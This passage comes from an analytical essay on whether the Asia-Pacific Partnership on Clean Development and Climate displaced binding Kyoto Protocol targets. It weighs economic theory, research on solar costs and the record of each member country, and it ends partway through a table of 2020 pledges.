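The Charter described the Partnership as a complement to Kyoto, and Japan treated it as one, keeping its binding target. MacGill and colleagues report that the members other than the United States and Australia said explicitly that the Partnership was no substitute for Kyoto. Japan was also one of the main buyers of credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, while China and India were likely to be the main sellers. So Japan could pay for projects in those two countries to help meet its target and also work with them on steel and cement in the Partnership. Projections for 2008 to 2012 implied payments to developing countries under Kyoto of €1 billion to €1.8 billion a year, many times the Partnership's budget.

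De Coninck and colleagues gave the economic reasoning for having both technology cooperation and targets. They identified two relevant market failures, which are situations where private decisions produce a poor result for society. The more familiar one is pollution. People who emit greenhouse gases do not pay for the damage, so they emit too much. Economists usually recommend a price on emissions, through a tax or a cap with tradable permits.

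The other failure is that companies do too little research when competitors can copy the results. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on research that would earn it $6 million and be worth another $12 million to competitors who copied the result. The research would benefit society by more than it cost, but the company would not do it because it would lose money. A price on emissions would make the invention more valuable without stopping the copying. Governments can fund research that companies would not, and countries that coordinate their research can avoid paying for the same work twice.

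Subsidized research can produce a better device, but it gives nobody a direct reason to install one that costs more than the polluting alternative. De Coninck and colleagues cite a basic rule of economic policy that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has problems to solve. The best climate policy would therefore probably include both a price on emissions and support for innovation.

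They also argue, in a point close to the technology-first view, that companies will do too little research even if today's carbon price is right. A company deciding today whether to begin twenty years of research needs to know how strict emissions policy will be when it ends, and no current government can credibly promise that. Cheaper technology could help by making strict targets more believable later, an idea studied more formally with game-theoretic models.

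The two-instrument argument is convincing as economics, but it describes what a sensible government would do if free to choose both policies. The theory doesn't rule out that a real government might adopt the cheap and popular one and use it as a reason to put off the other. Supporters of emission caps also had doubts about what was politically possible. De Coninck, Bakker and colleagues (2007), in *Agreement on technology?*, described a global cap with tradable permits as the most efficient agreement in theory, but thought it highly uncertain that governments would accept an effective one.

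### Evidence from joint research

Research agreements run by the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mainly rich countries, offer some evidence that light forms of cooperation can work. Under these "Implementing Agreements", governments choose which technologies to work on and share the research tasks.

The OECD working paper *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change* uses patent data from 33 countries between 1970 and 2009 to examine how such agreements affect co-invention, in which people from different countries invent something together. It covers seven technologies and finds that membership of an agreement had a significant effect. It estimates that extending membership to more countries would raise co-invention by about 90 percent in wind power and fuel cells, and by more in biofuels, solar panels and carbon capture.

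The 90 percent increase is a projection for countries that had not joined, and it may start from a small number of joint patents. Countries whose scientists already work together are also more likely to join the same agreement, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis separates that tendency from the effect of joining. An increase in joint patents also does not show that emissions fell.

Even so, this is better evidence than anyone collected on the Partnership, and it makes dismissing voluntary research agreements completely hard to defend. It is less informative about China and India, which were not among the OECD countries in the data.

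### Why solar panels and batteries became cheap

Since the Sydney meeting, solar power has been a test of what makes clean technology cheap. By the mid-2010s, modules cost less than $1 per watt of capacity, according to *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, an Imperial College working paper, and they have become several times cheaper since. Prins and Rayner were right that cheap substitutes would change what was possible, but they were less successful at predicting where they would come from.

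Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, developed a method for measuring how much each cause contributed to the fall in module costs. They wrote the cost of a module as an equation of factors that changed over time, such as its efficiency, the price of its materials and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each change had reduced or raised the cost, and traced the changes to broader causes such as research or larger-scale production.

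In a conference abstract, Trancik attributed about 70 percent of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to public and private research and development. Larger factories became important after that. She told MIT News that policies that helped the market grow accounted for about 60 percent of the whole decline, and government-funded research for roughly 30 percent. Those policies included subsidies, feed-in tariffs (which guarantee producers a price) and renewable portfolio standards (which require power companies to supply a minimum share of renewable electricity).

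The 70 percent and 30 percent figures are compatible. They cover different periods, and the 70 percent includes private research, some of which companies did because subsidies and mandates had given them customers.

These findings partly support putting research first, since the early progress came mainly from laboratories. But they count against waiting for cheap technology before creating demand for it. According to MacGill and colleagues, the ABARE launch study recommended that the necessary technologies be ready for use before governments adopted policies to pull them into the market. Yet such policies were a large part of what made solar panels cheap. Prins and Rayner had also warned that subsidies for particular technologies, such as renewable energy, usually fail. They were wrong about solar power, although the policies that worked were national or local, as they had recommended, and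 not a global carbon market.

Lithium-ion battery packs now cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010. It is harder to credit climate policy with the early progress, because the first mass market was for laptops and phones. Later demand came largely from electric cars, which many governments subsidized or required manufacturers to sell. As with solar panels, both research and mass production helped lower the price.

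The solar estimates don't include a separate share for international partnerships. Any contribution from the IEA agreements would be part of the share for research. The Asia-Pacific Partnership had no mandates or subsidies for deployment, and Howard's government, which heavily promoted the partnership, refused to expand Australia's renewable energy requirement.

Binding targets may have done more for solar power than their critics allowed. The European Union was counting on renewable energy to help meet its Kyoto target, so some of the demand that made panels cheaper probably came from governments with caps to meet. How much is uncertain, because European governments also wanted energy security and new industries, and American states adopted renewable portfolio standards even though the United States had no Kyoto target.

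## The case that the partnerships displaced binding commitments

The economic case for combining technology cooperation with emission targets assumes that governments will pursue both. Critics of the Partnership thought some of its members were promoting technology cooperation to resist targets. Jeffrey McGee, a legal scholar at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and Ros Taplin, an environmental researcher at the University of New South Wales, developed this criticism in a series of articles from 2006.

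The boldest claim in McGee and Taplin's *The role of the Asia Pacific Partnership in discursive contestation* (2009) is that the United States, Australia, Japan and Canada used the Partnership to contest any deeper targets for developed countries after 2012. The US's earlier rejection of Kyoto does not refute this claim, which is about later targets and also covers two countries that had Kyoto targets.

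On this account, the Partnership offered a rival model of climate policy. Each government would choose its own voluntary goal for emissions intensity, officials and companies would work together sector by sector, and trade would spread the better technology. Governments would spend a little public money, mainly to give firms information they lacked. The visits to Indian power plants fit this description well, because they were meant to show managers savings they had overlooked.

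McGee and Taplin called the outlook "deregulatory ecological modernisation". Ecological modernisation is the view that better technology can reconcile economic growth with environmental protection, and the deregulatory version relies mostly on markets to achieve this. This outlook competed with Kyoto's carbon market as well as its targets, because a tradable permit has value only if someone has to meet an emissions cap.

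### What an analysis of official texts can show

McGee and Taplin use discourse analysis. They took their concept of a discourse partly from the political theorist John Dryzek, who defines it as "a shared set of concepts, categories, and ideas" through which people make sense of a situation. An analyst reads charters, declarations and speeches for what their writers take for granted, such as who ought to act first or what a government may require of a company, and then compares these assumptions with those behind another institution.

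The UN climate convention includes a fairness principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries take the lead. Kyoto applied it by giving targets only to industrialized members, whereas the Asia-Pacific Partnership's Charter offered every member the same voluntary terms. In *The Asia-Pacific partnership and market-liberal discourse in global climate governance*, McGee and Taplin (2014) used comparisons of this sort to examine the members' claim that they were complementing the UN process. They found the Partnership's market-liberal assumptions to be in significant tension with the UN's more interventionist and equity-based principles.

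This finding about ideas is reasonable, though the contrast is one of degree. Kyoto also relies on markets, largely because President Clinton's negotiators pressed for emissions trading. And governments can belong to two agreements with conflicting principles without either weakening the other.

In *Exclusive Minilateralism*, McGee (2011) distinguishes scholars who test hypotheses about how ideas affect states from "critical" scholars, who study how powerful actors use ideas to shape what others accept as normal. He is open that his own work belongs to the critical tradition, which does not set out to test causes. If two governments signed the same charter, and only one would have accepted a cap without it, the charter displaced a commitment only in that country. An analyst who had only the text could not tell which country that was.

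The method also makes it hard to tell when a discourse has lost influence, because an analyst with several discourses to choose from can usually find one that is growing. In 2009, McGee and Taplin thought the deregulatory discourse had lost influence after new governments took office in the United States and Australia. Two years later, McGee found growing support for a related discourse, which held that a few large emitters should settle climate policy among themselves. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns the content of policy and the second concerns who negotiates it.

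To show that the partnerships displaced binding commitments, critics need to explain how a partnership could change a decision. It could do so in at least four ways. It could give a government political cover at home, offer a rival model for the UN talks, weaken other countries' reasons to join a binding treaty, or divert officials, money and attention.

### Political cover at home

A partnership gives a government cover if it satisfies enough voters or legislators that the government can avoid a commitment it would otherwise have made. Good evidence of this would be surveys showing that demand for targets fell after the partnership launched, or internal papers in which officials planned for this effect.

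Critics' evidence consisted mostly of descriptions of the Partnership as a substitute for Kyoto. According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, opponents, including many environmental groups, believed that governments had created it to replace the Protocol. The Christian Science Monitor's *Climate summit challenges Kyoto's approach*, published as ministers gathered in Sydney, called the meeting a summit of "what many see as an American-led alternative" to the treaty.

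Some of Kyoto's opponents hoped the Partnership would displace binding commitments. Soon after it was announced, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed its potential to "supplant such a regime as the operative post-2012 framework" in a letter titled *A Better Environmental Treaty*. But the institute was not a government, and it had already opposed Kyoto.

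The Partnership could also provide political cover only among people who believed in it, and the environmental groups that called it a substitute for Kyoto clearly did not. Opinion experiments can test more directly whether the wider public becomes less concerned when it sees voluntary action.

President Bush faced little pressure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate had indicated in 1997 that it would oppose any climate treaty that bound only developed countries, and ratification needs two-thirds of its votes. Political cover for staying out of Kyoto could have mattered more in Australia, where a change of government was enough to bring about ratification in 2007. But by then, any such cover the Partnership had given Howard's government had ended.

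### A rival template: the Sydney Declaration

The Partnership could also have given UN negotiators a weaker model to copy, and so influenced governments that never joined it. To show this, a critic would have to trace an idea from the Partnership to a UN text and find a government that gave up a stronger demand in the process. McGee traced the first part of such a path through two initiatives of 2007.

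One came from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), an informal group of 21 economies that mainly discusses trade. Every member of the Partnership except India belongs to APEC. Australia hosted APEC's leaders in Sydney in September 2007, three months before the UN climate convention's members met in Bali and opened talks on climate action after 2012.

Howard's government wanted the leaders to agree on an aspirational long-term goal for global emissions. China was reluctant to discuss global goals, and the resulting Sydney Declaration committed the leaders only to work towards "a common understanding" on such a goal.

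The leaders did set a goal of reducing energy intensity, which is energy use per unit of economic output, by 25 percent between 2005 and 2030, or a little over 1.1 percent a year. If the region met that goal while its output grew by 3 percent a year, its energy use would still rise by 57 percent over the period. Emissions could rise by less if the energy became cleaner, but the Declaration did not require that. The goal also applied to the region as a whole, so no country would be responsible for missing it.

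McGee saw the Declaration as a continuation of the Partnership's approach, with its voluntary research, shared information and intensity goals. The Declaration is more useful evidence than the Partnership's Charter in one respect, because it shows the leaders openly trying to influence the UN talks. They said they wanted to "pave the way for an effective post-2012 international arrangement". Both sides of the argument can cite that wording, since a government could use it whether it sincerely wanted a UN agreement or hoped to steer the talks towards a weaker one.

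### The Major Economies Meetings

The other initiative was US President Bush's 2007 proposal for a series of meetings among fifteen of the largest economies and emitters. The countries would develop a long-term global goal for greenhouse gases, and each would then set its own medium-term targets and programmes according to its national circumstances. The White House said the meetings would build on the Partnership. Representatives of industries such as power generation would draw up a common work programme on best practice, much as the Partnership's task forces did.

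The clearest documentary link in the critics' case is the American government's proposal to use the Partnership's methods in discussions among the major emitters about what each would promise next.

The last of Bush's meetings was in Hokkaido, Japan, in July 2008, at the end of the G8 summit. The leaders endorsed a "shared vision" of a long-term goal without giving a figure. They said that developed countries would act to achieve absolute reductions in emissions but added that, "where applicable", these countries might first stop the growth of their emissions. McGee notes that this wording accommodated the Bush administration, which planned to stop the growth of American emissions by 2025 and had no plan to cut them before then. Several countries with binding caps had therefore agreed to wording that suited a large emitter without one. They might have done the same in any forum, since the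 United States was not offering more.

McGee thought the practices of these forums then spread to the UN summit in Copenhagen in 2009. There, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted the Copenhagen Accord in private, and countries later submitted pledges of their own choosing. He called the summit strong evidence that key states were willing to bypass the open UN process for small meetings of the kind the Partnership, APEC and the Major Economies Meetings had pioneered.

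The Accord resembles the Partnership and the Major Economies Meetings, but other explanations are at least as good as their influence. The leaders had no agreed text on the final day, and a handful of them could write one faster than 190 delegations could. Self-chosen pledges dated back to at least 1991, when Japan proposed a version called "pledge and review" during the negotiations on the original convention. Showing that the Partnership or the Meetings influenced the Accord would require drafts or testimony connecting them to it.

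The meetings' history after Bush left office also complicates the critics' case. In March 2009 the Obama administration renamed them the Major Economies Forum. That July, the leaders of its seventeen members recognized the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2 degrees Celsius, though they could not agree on a collective figure for medium-term cuts. Within a year, much the same group had gone from a vision without a number to a temperature limit. The participating governments, especially the American one, seem to have mattered more than the format.

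Which countries were left out may also have mattered. The political theorist Robyn Eckersley, whose criticisms McGee summarizes, objected that small forums would probably exclude the states most exposed to climate change, such as low-lying islands. UN decisions normally need consensus, so even a small island state can hold one up. A group of large emitters does not face that pressure for stricter limits, so its agreements could be weaker even if no member intends it.

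But Eckersley also observed that many of the main disputes in the UN talks were between the largest emitters. Those disputes would have obstructed strict targets with or without a rival forum. As a remedy, she proposed a council of fifteen states inside the UN process, with seats for vulnerable countries. McGee thought this was promising, so he did not object to small groups as such.

### A friendly neighbour or a Trojan horse

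The members consistently said they were adding to the UN process. They described the Partnership in its Charter as an addition to Kyoto, and the Bush administration said the Major Economies Meetings would "complement" the UN's work. Vihma (2009), in *Friendly neighbor or Trojan Horse?*, examined how the Partnership, the Major Economies Meetings and the G8 interacted with the UN climate regime. The members' assurances can be read in either of the ways his title suggests, as sincere or as cover for weakening that regime.

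The agreements made in all three forums were soft law, meaning they were not legally binding. Many scholars place agreements on a scale from soft to hard law, according to how far each one obliges its members, how precise its rules are, and whether it gives any outside body the authority to interpret or enforce them. Kyoto was hard law by the first two measures and its compliance committee had some authority, while the Partnership was soft law by all three.

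Soft law has advantages. Governments can agree on it more quickly because they risk less if they later fall short. In the United States it also avoids the Senate, where environmental treaties have waited many years for a vote. Officials who work together informally may come to trust one another and accept firmer rules later. A forum of this kind would work well alongside a binding treaty.

But soft law also attracts governments that want to look active, because it requires little of them. The members' assurances cannot settle whether the Partnership was a friendly neighbour to the UN talks or a Trojan horse, since members would give the same assurances in either case. Their conduct in the UN talks is more informative. Members of a friendly neighbour would bring solutions back to the UN and accept commitments there, while members of a Trojan horse would cite their forum as a reason to refuse.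 Japan kept its Kyoto target, which is consistent with a friendly neighbour. It is harder to establish whether Japan and Canada would have accepted stricter targets for the years after 2012 if the Partnership had never existed.

McGee, a critic of the Partnership, treated its links to the meetings of major economies as the spread of a rival model. Kellow, a supporter, saw the same links as signs of progress. Kellow credited the Partnership with preparing the ground for those meetings and called it an "important building block".

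The critics thought a technology partnership could exist without undermining binding commitments. Taplin and McGee (2010), in *The Asia‐Pacific Partnership*, suggested that its members might set up joint regional emissions trading, since the United States, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Japan were all establishing national schemes. They listed many obstacles to the Partnership complementing Kyoto, including inadequate funding, the lack of an assessment of its emission reductions, and the United States' limited interest in the UN talks. Most of these were defects of this particular partnership that governments could have corrected.

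### Less reason for others to join

Countries join a binding treaty partly for benefits such as technology, finance and a good reputation. A partnership that supplies these without an emissions cap makes the treaty less attractive. Suppose joining a treaty would cost a country $4 billion and bring it technology worth $3 billion and other benefits worth $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. If a partnership offers the same technology without a cap, the treaty adds only $2 billion of benefits for the same $4 billion, so the country stays out.

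The clearest evidence for this effect would be a government that had been preparing to accept a target but changed course after joining the Partnership, or after seeing that it could. Critics could cite the interest shown by New Zealand, Russia and Mexico, but all three had ratified Kyoto, and New Zealand and Russia had targets under it. New Zealand released cabinet minutes in October 2006 indicating that it wished to take part, starting with the task forces. Nothing in the three countries' interest suggests that they saw the Partnership as a way to avoid binding commitments.

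The Partnership also offered too little money to make Kyoto much less valuable to China and India. By 2008 its seven governments had pledged only US$200 million in public money, according to State Department figures that McGee cites. China and India could get far more through Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism without accepting a cap on their emissions.

The large research programme that Prins and Rayner wanted would do more to lower emissions than the Partnership did, but it would also remove more of the reward for accepting a binding target if its benefits went to every country regardless of its targets. Governments could avoid this problem by reserving some of the benefits for countries with binding commitments. The Partnership's small budget is evidence against this kind of displacement, but not against political cover, which a government can get from a cheap initiative.

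### Officials, money and attention

Every new climate forum takes some of ministers' time and ministries' budgets for climate diplomacy. Rowan (2019), in *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, found that states had created more than 60 climate institutions in addition to the UN-led process. Some of their officials would presumably have worked on the UN talks instead. But Rowan also notes that these institutions took up neglected topics and brought together different participants, and such work need not weaken the UN process.

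To show that the Partnership diverted resources from the UN process, a critic could compare the size and seniority of UN delegations before and after 2005, or find a budget from which a government moved money. Critics produced no such comparison, and the Partnership's own budget was too small to have deprived the UN process of much.

McGee observes that poor states struggle to pay for delegates and legal advice at UN meetings, while large countries often send several hundred people. An extra round of meetings would burden the smallest delegations most, but neither the Partnership nor the Major Economies Meetings invited those countries. The additional work was slight for the United States and China.

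The critics had better evidence that the partnerships faced less scrutiny. Environmental groups could attend UN meetings and lobby negotiators there, but they had no access to the Major Economies Meetings or to the Partnership's governing committee. McGee and Taplin noted that access improved slightly in 2008, when American officials invited non-governmental organizations and local governments to a "breakfast briefing" on the Partnership. Less scrutiny may well have made it easier for governments to settle on undemanding goals. That is a serious objection to how the forums worked, but it does not show that their members would otherwise have agreed to binding goals.

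### Empty institutions

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov offers a harsher explanation, that some international bodies achieve so little because their creators deliberately deny them the capacity to make policy or carry it out. He calls these bodies *empty institutions*. His examples include the Copenhagen Accord and the UN forest forum, which governments set up after failing to agree on a forest treaty.

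In Dimitrov's account, governments create empty institutions for two purposes. One is to hide a failed negotiation by giving the public an impression of progress. The other is to provide a decoy, which takes the place of a stronger agreement that might have been reached and reduces the pressure for one. Only decoys cause displacement, because institutions that hide a failure are created after governments have already refused a stronger agreement.

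Empty institutions and weak ones can be hard to tell apart from outside because both have vague goals and small budgets. They differ in what their creators wanted, which the creators' conduct can partly reveal. If an institution is weak, one would expect to find members who asked for more money or stronger rules and lost the argument. The creators of an empty one would keep these out of its mandate, resist later attempts to add them, and continue to praise the institution after it failed to deliver.

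By this standard, the Sydney Declaration looks weak in at least one respect. Australia asked for a global emissions goal and settled for less because China objected. The intensity goal gives more reason for suspicion, because it required no specific action from any country.

As a technology programme, the Partnership was probably weak but real. The Bush administration fought Congress over its funding, and would have had little reason to do so if it had wanted the programme only for show.

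As an agreement about emissions, it was much closer to Dimitrov's description. Its founders left out targets and outside checks on results from the start, and campaigners failed to get targets added. But the American and Australian governments had already refused Kyoto's targets, so they would be expected to leave targets out whether they meant the agreement as a decoy or simply wanted to show that their refusal had produced something.

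## Whether the seven members would have accepted targets otherwise

The American and Australian governments had both refused Kyoto's targets by the middle of 2002, three years before they announced the Partnership. On one view, the Partnership therefore resulted from the two refusals, and there was little commitment for it to displace because the other founders either had no target or kept the one they had.

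The dates are right, but McGee and Taplin's claim in *The role of the Asia Pacific Partnership in discursive contestation* is about targets after 2012, and governments made most of their decisions about those targets while the Partnership was running. Testing the claim requires determining, for each member, whether a post-2012 target was a realistic possibility and whether the Partnership or something else explains the government's decision.

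### The United States

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the resolution said the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that set new emission limits for industrialized countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period.

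The resolution had no legal force, as the Republican politician Jack Kemp acknowledged in an article that a senator entered into that day's Congressional Record (1997). But ratifying a treaty takes 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, and no senator had opposed a condition that the Kyoto Protocol later failed to meet. President Clinton signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001) says he opposed it because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also cited the Senate's vote. In the same letter, he abandoned his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, partly because no technology for capturing it was commercially available. Near the end, he wrote that he was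 "very optimistic" about developing technologies with allies. The letter thus contained both the refusal and the proposed alternative more than four years before the Partnership, which makes it about the strongest evidence available for the symptom view.

Congress might still have changed course. Several bills would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. They would have bound American companies, not the country, but a president could hardly promise other governments a target without such a law. A modest cap won 43 Senate votes in October 2003 and 38 in June 2005, five weeks before the Partnership's announcement. In June 2008, 48 senators voted to advance a stronger bill, and six absent senators said they would have done the same, but it needed 60 votes. The House of Representatives passed a cap by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on their version in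 July 2010.

Support for a cap rose after July 2005, when it should have fallen if the Partnership had given opponents a useful excuse. This is only a rough test, because the Democrats won control of Congress in 2006 and the bills differed. Support might also have risen faster without the Partnership. But there are much better explanations for the cap's failure in 2010, including the recession, the doubts of senators from coal states, and almost united Republican opposition. Congress had barely been willing to fund the Partnership, so it seems unlikely that the same legislators gave up a cap because of it.

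President Obama wanted a cap, but his administration made clear from the start that it would accept legally binding emission commitments only if the large developing emitters did too, according to Biniaz (2019) in *The Paris Agreement*. Biniaz was the US government's lead climate lawyer until early 2017. The condition came from the Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution. In *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, Biniaz writes that the resolution influenced the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations. So the United States had no realistic prospect of accepting a binding target during the Partnership's life unless China and India changed their positions.

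### Australia

Australia may support the critics' argument better. Its government can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, so the cabinet was the only obstacle to ratification.

Howard told parliament in June 2002 that ratifying would lead to job losses and damage industry while developing countries and the United States remained outside the treaty's limits. His government nevertheless said it would try to meet Australia's Kyoto target. It objected more to being bound by the target, and to the stricter targets that might follow, than to the target itself. The Labor opposition promised to ratify but lost the October 2004 election, so Australia had already passed up one chance to ratify before the Partnership existed.

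Political cover could have mattered between July 2005 and the next election, in November 2007. Public concern about global warming was high for most of that time, probably partly because of a severe drought. In a 2006 poll by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, 68 percent of Australians agreed that global warming was a serious and pressing problem and that the country should act at once, even at significant cost. Howard, who had resisted a domestic cap for years, announced in June 2007 that Australia would have an emissions trading scheme by 2012. If he had hoped the Partnership would satisfy voters, he seems to have concluded by then that it had not.

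Labor won, and Kevin Rudd ratified the Protocol on 3 December 2007, the day he took office. Voters had reasons besides Kyoto to reject Howard, who had governed for eleven years and whose labour laws were unpopular. No poll shows how much pressure he would have faced without the Partnership. But Rudd ratified just before the target period opened in January 2008, so Australia was bound for the full five years, and any delay the Partnership caused did not reduce the emissions the treaty covered.

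Australia then stayed in the Partnership until it closed, and in 2012 became the only one of the seven members to accept a second Kyoto target. The target was weak, at half a percent below 1990 levels by 2020, and Australia could use allowances left over from the previous period to help meet it. Still, membership did not prevent a willing government from taking on binding commitments.

The share of Australians in the Lowy poll who wanted immediate, costly climate action fell to 41 percent by 2011. Voluntary cooperation probably did not cause the decline. Most of it came after the financial crisis, during a bitter political fight over carbon pricing, when few Australians were probably thinking about the Partnership.

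### Canada

Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 with a target of 6 percent below 1990 levels, although its emissions were already about a fifth above them. Stephen Harper's Conservatives won power in January 2006, and within months his environment minister called the target unreachable and expressed interest in the Partnership. In April 2007 the government proposed rules for industry based on emissions intensity. Opposition parties, which together held a majority in parliament, passed a law that June requiring a plan to meet the Kyoto target. The government published a plan that would not meet the target, and Canada joined the Partnership in October.

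Canada's case looks more like political cover than anything that happened in Washington. Its government was under domestic pressure to honour a binding target, and it joined a forum where nobody would ask it to. But the minister had dismissed the target more than a year before Canada joined, and by then meeting it would have required very deep cuts or spending heavily on foreign credits. Membership may have made the decision not to meet the target easier to defend, but there is no sign that it led to that decision.

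Canada announced its withdrawal from the Protocol in December 2011, eight months after the Partnership closed. The government said staying in would cost about C$14 billion and that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. It had already copied the American emissions goal for 2020. Because most of Canada's exports went to the United States, ministers had a strong reason to avoid stricter limits than their neighbour's, and that reason did not depend on the Partnership.

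### China, India and South Korea

For the three remaining founders without targets, the Partnership could have replaced only a future commitment. Kellow noted that China and India had already signalled that they would refuse one. China's leaders feared that UN commitments would slow economic growth, whereas the Partnership offered technology and advice on saving energy without that risk.

The Partnership could have kept China from accepting an emissions cap only if China had been willing to accept one in exchange for technology, and if the Partnership had supplied enough technology to make that exchange unnecessary. Neither seems to be true. In the UN talks, China wanted rich countries to cut their emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 and to spend at least half a percent of their national income on helping poorer countries with climate change. The Partnership, with a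 few tens of millions of dollars a year, was no substitute for that, and China did not reduce its demands or its efforts in the UN after joining.

India attached a condition to its membership. In *A rival to the Kyoto Protocol?*, the Indian energy researcher Parikh quotes the government as joining "without supplanting the Kyoto Protocol in any manner" and without changing any country's commitments under the convention. She went to the Sydney meeting with misgivings because India was benefiting from Kyoto. It had submitted 225 projects for carbon credits, more than any other country, while the Partnership offered no funds and treated patents as sacrosanct. She concluded that the Partnership was a second-best arrangement that at least gave the United States and Australia something to do. India wanted no targets for itself, but it had a financial interest in stricter targets for rich countries,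 because the credits were valuable only while those countries had binding targets to meet.

South Korea was the most likely of the three to take on a target. It had joined the OECD, the club of mainly rich economies, in 1996, yet Kyoto treated it as a developing country. In the UN talks it sought a middle position, proposing an international registry in which developing countries would list their climate measures. It wanted some of those measures to earn credits. In 2009 it volunteered to keep its 2020 emissions 30 percent below the projected level. In 2012 it passed a law creating a compulsory emissions trading scheme, which opened in 2015. South Korean companies came under a binding cap soon after the Partnership ended, though the country had no cap under a treaty.

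### Japan and its divided ministries

If the Partnership weakened any founder's commitment to binding targets, it was most likely Japan's. Japan had a target of 6 percent below 1990 levels, and its public was proud of the treaty named after Kyoto. But in 2006 its emissions were 6.2 percent above the 1990 level, so it had to cut them by about 11.5 percent or make up the difference with forests and purchased credits.

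Japan's ministries disagreed with one another. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wanted to protect the competitiveness of Japanese companies. The Environment Ministry had less money and fewer staff, and had gained full ministerial rank only in 2001. The Foreign Ministry cared about Japan's reputation as an environmental leader and its alliance with the United States. At some UN meetings, two Japanese officials gave different views on the government's behalf.

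In 2004, before the Partnership existed, METI and Japan's Environment Ministry each published their ideas for the years after 2012. METI's committee argued that Japan's target was proving hard to reach, and that a future agreement should include all the major emitters and hold competing industries to common standards. The Environment Ministry wanted another stringent numerical commitment, though it was open to something other than a fixed cap. It also credited the Kyoto target with enabling domestic policies that Japan might never have agreed on otherwise.

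Japanese business had decided against binding targets even earlier. Keidanren, the main business federation, announced a voluntary plan in 1997, partly to head off regulation. After Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, Keidanren's leaders called the treaty a failure because it let the largest emitter withdraw. They also thought the 1990 base year was unfair because it gave Japanese factories no credit for their greatest energy savings, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Britain benefited from its switch from coal to gas, and Germany from the collapse of East German industry, both of which happened after 1990.

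Japan was the last of the six founders to join, and did so at the last minute. An internal State Department memo shows that the White House Council on Environmental Quality worried that Japan would push for emission targets, which the memo presented as harmful to economic growth. The memo, which is better evidence of American intentions than anything in the Charter, indicates that the White House wanted a partnership in which targets would not come up, and thought in 2005 that Japan might raise them.

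The worry proved unnecessary. METI ran Japan's part in the Partnership, and Japanese officials and companies took part in more than 30 projects. The Environment Ministry accepted this on the understanding that the Kyoto Protocol remained in place, while the Foreign Ministry mostly sided with METI for the sake of relations with Washington. Japan satisfied business and the Americans by joining, and the public, environmental groups and much of the press by staying in Kyoto.

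### Japan's sectoral proposal

The Partnership most clearly influenced Japan's UN policy on a proposal to set targets industry by industry. Officials would estimate how far each major industry in a country could cut its emissions, given its expected output and the best technology available. The sum of these estimates would be a starting point for negotiating a national cap. Japan suggested that the Partnership's work on steel, cement and power could supply the data.

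Suppose two countries each make 100 million tonnes of steel a year, and the best plants emit 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. If the first country emits 2.2 tonnes per tonne of steel, it could save 40 million tonnes a year by matching them. If the second already emits only 1.9, it could save 10 million, so its cap would require a smaller cut. Japan, which has some of the world's most efficient steelworks, expected to be in the second country's position.

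Japan's sectoral proposal can be read as evidence for or against the view that the Partnership displaced binding targets. Members of the Partnership chose their own actions, whereas Japan wanted to use sectoral analysis to set national commitments that could be legally binding, and it wanted large developing countries to take part. In that respect, Japan was trying to make voluntary work part of a binding treaty. But the method would also have supported an easier target for Japan, and Keidanren preferred a voluntary version. If the Partnership had a weakening effect in Japan, it probably reduced the size of the next target more than the willingness to accept one.

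Japan strengthened its offer during 2009. In March the government was considering six options for its 2020 emissions target, from a 4 percent rise above 1990 levels to a 25 percent cut. The business federation Keidanren took out newspaper advertisements supporting the 4 percent rise. Prime Minister Taro Aso chose a cut of about 8 percent in June, and his successor, Yukio Hatoyama, raised it to 25 percent in September, on condition that all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement.

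### Japan's refusal of a second Kyoto period

At the opening of the UN summit in Cancun in November 2010, a Japanese negotiator announced that Japan would not accept a second Kyoto target under any circumstances. The government's main reason was that countries with Kyoto targets produced only about 27 percent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide. It argued that renewing those targets would lock in an arrangement that left out the United States and China, and reduce the pressure for a better one. It said it wanted a single, legally binding agreement covering all major emitters.

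Japan's refusal fits McGee and Taplin's prediction, since a member of the Partnership did resist further binding targets. But METI had published Japan's reasons in 2004 and business leaders had voiced them in 2001, and they would have been just as valid without the Partnership. Japan also did not offer the Partnership as a replacement. It called for a binding treaty, which it had no need to do if it preferred voluntary cooperation, although the call carried little risk because Japan knew that the United States and China would probably never agree to one.

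The Partnership may have helped METI in its argument with the Environment Ministry by giving it a working example to cite. Cabinet papers from 2008 to 2010 could show whether it did. The rest of the evidence suggests that Japan would have refused anyway, mainly because its largest trading partners had no caps.

Japan met its first target by counting forests and purchased credits, although its emissions averaged slightly more than their base-year level over the five years. The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 later led the government to abandon the 25 percent goal, but the accident happened after the refusal at Cancun and so cannot explain it.

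### From Bali to Paris

The seven decisions contributed to UN talks that moved away from binding targets. At Bali in December 2007, governments agreed to negotiate what both rich and poor countries would do after 2012. The United States, Japan and Canada opposed including any numerical range for cuts in the text, and the final decision called only for "deep cuts". The Copenhagen summit two years later failed to adopt a treaty and only took note of the Copenhagen Accord. The table shows the 2020 pledges that the Partnership's members then chose and submitted, alongside any legal obligations each later accepted under Kyoto.

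| Member | Pledge for 2020 under the Copenhagen Accord | Kyoto target for 2013 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 17 percent below 2005, if Congress passed a law | None |
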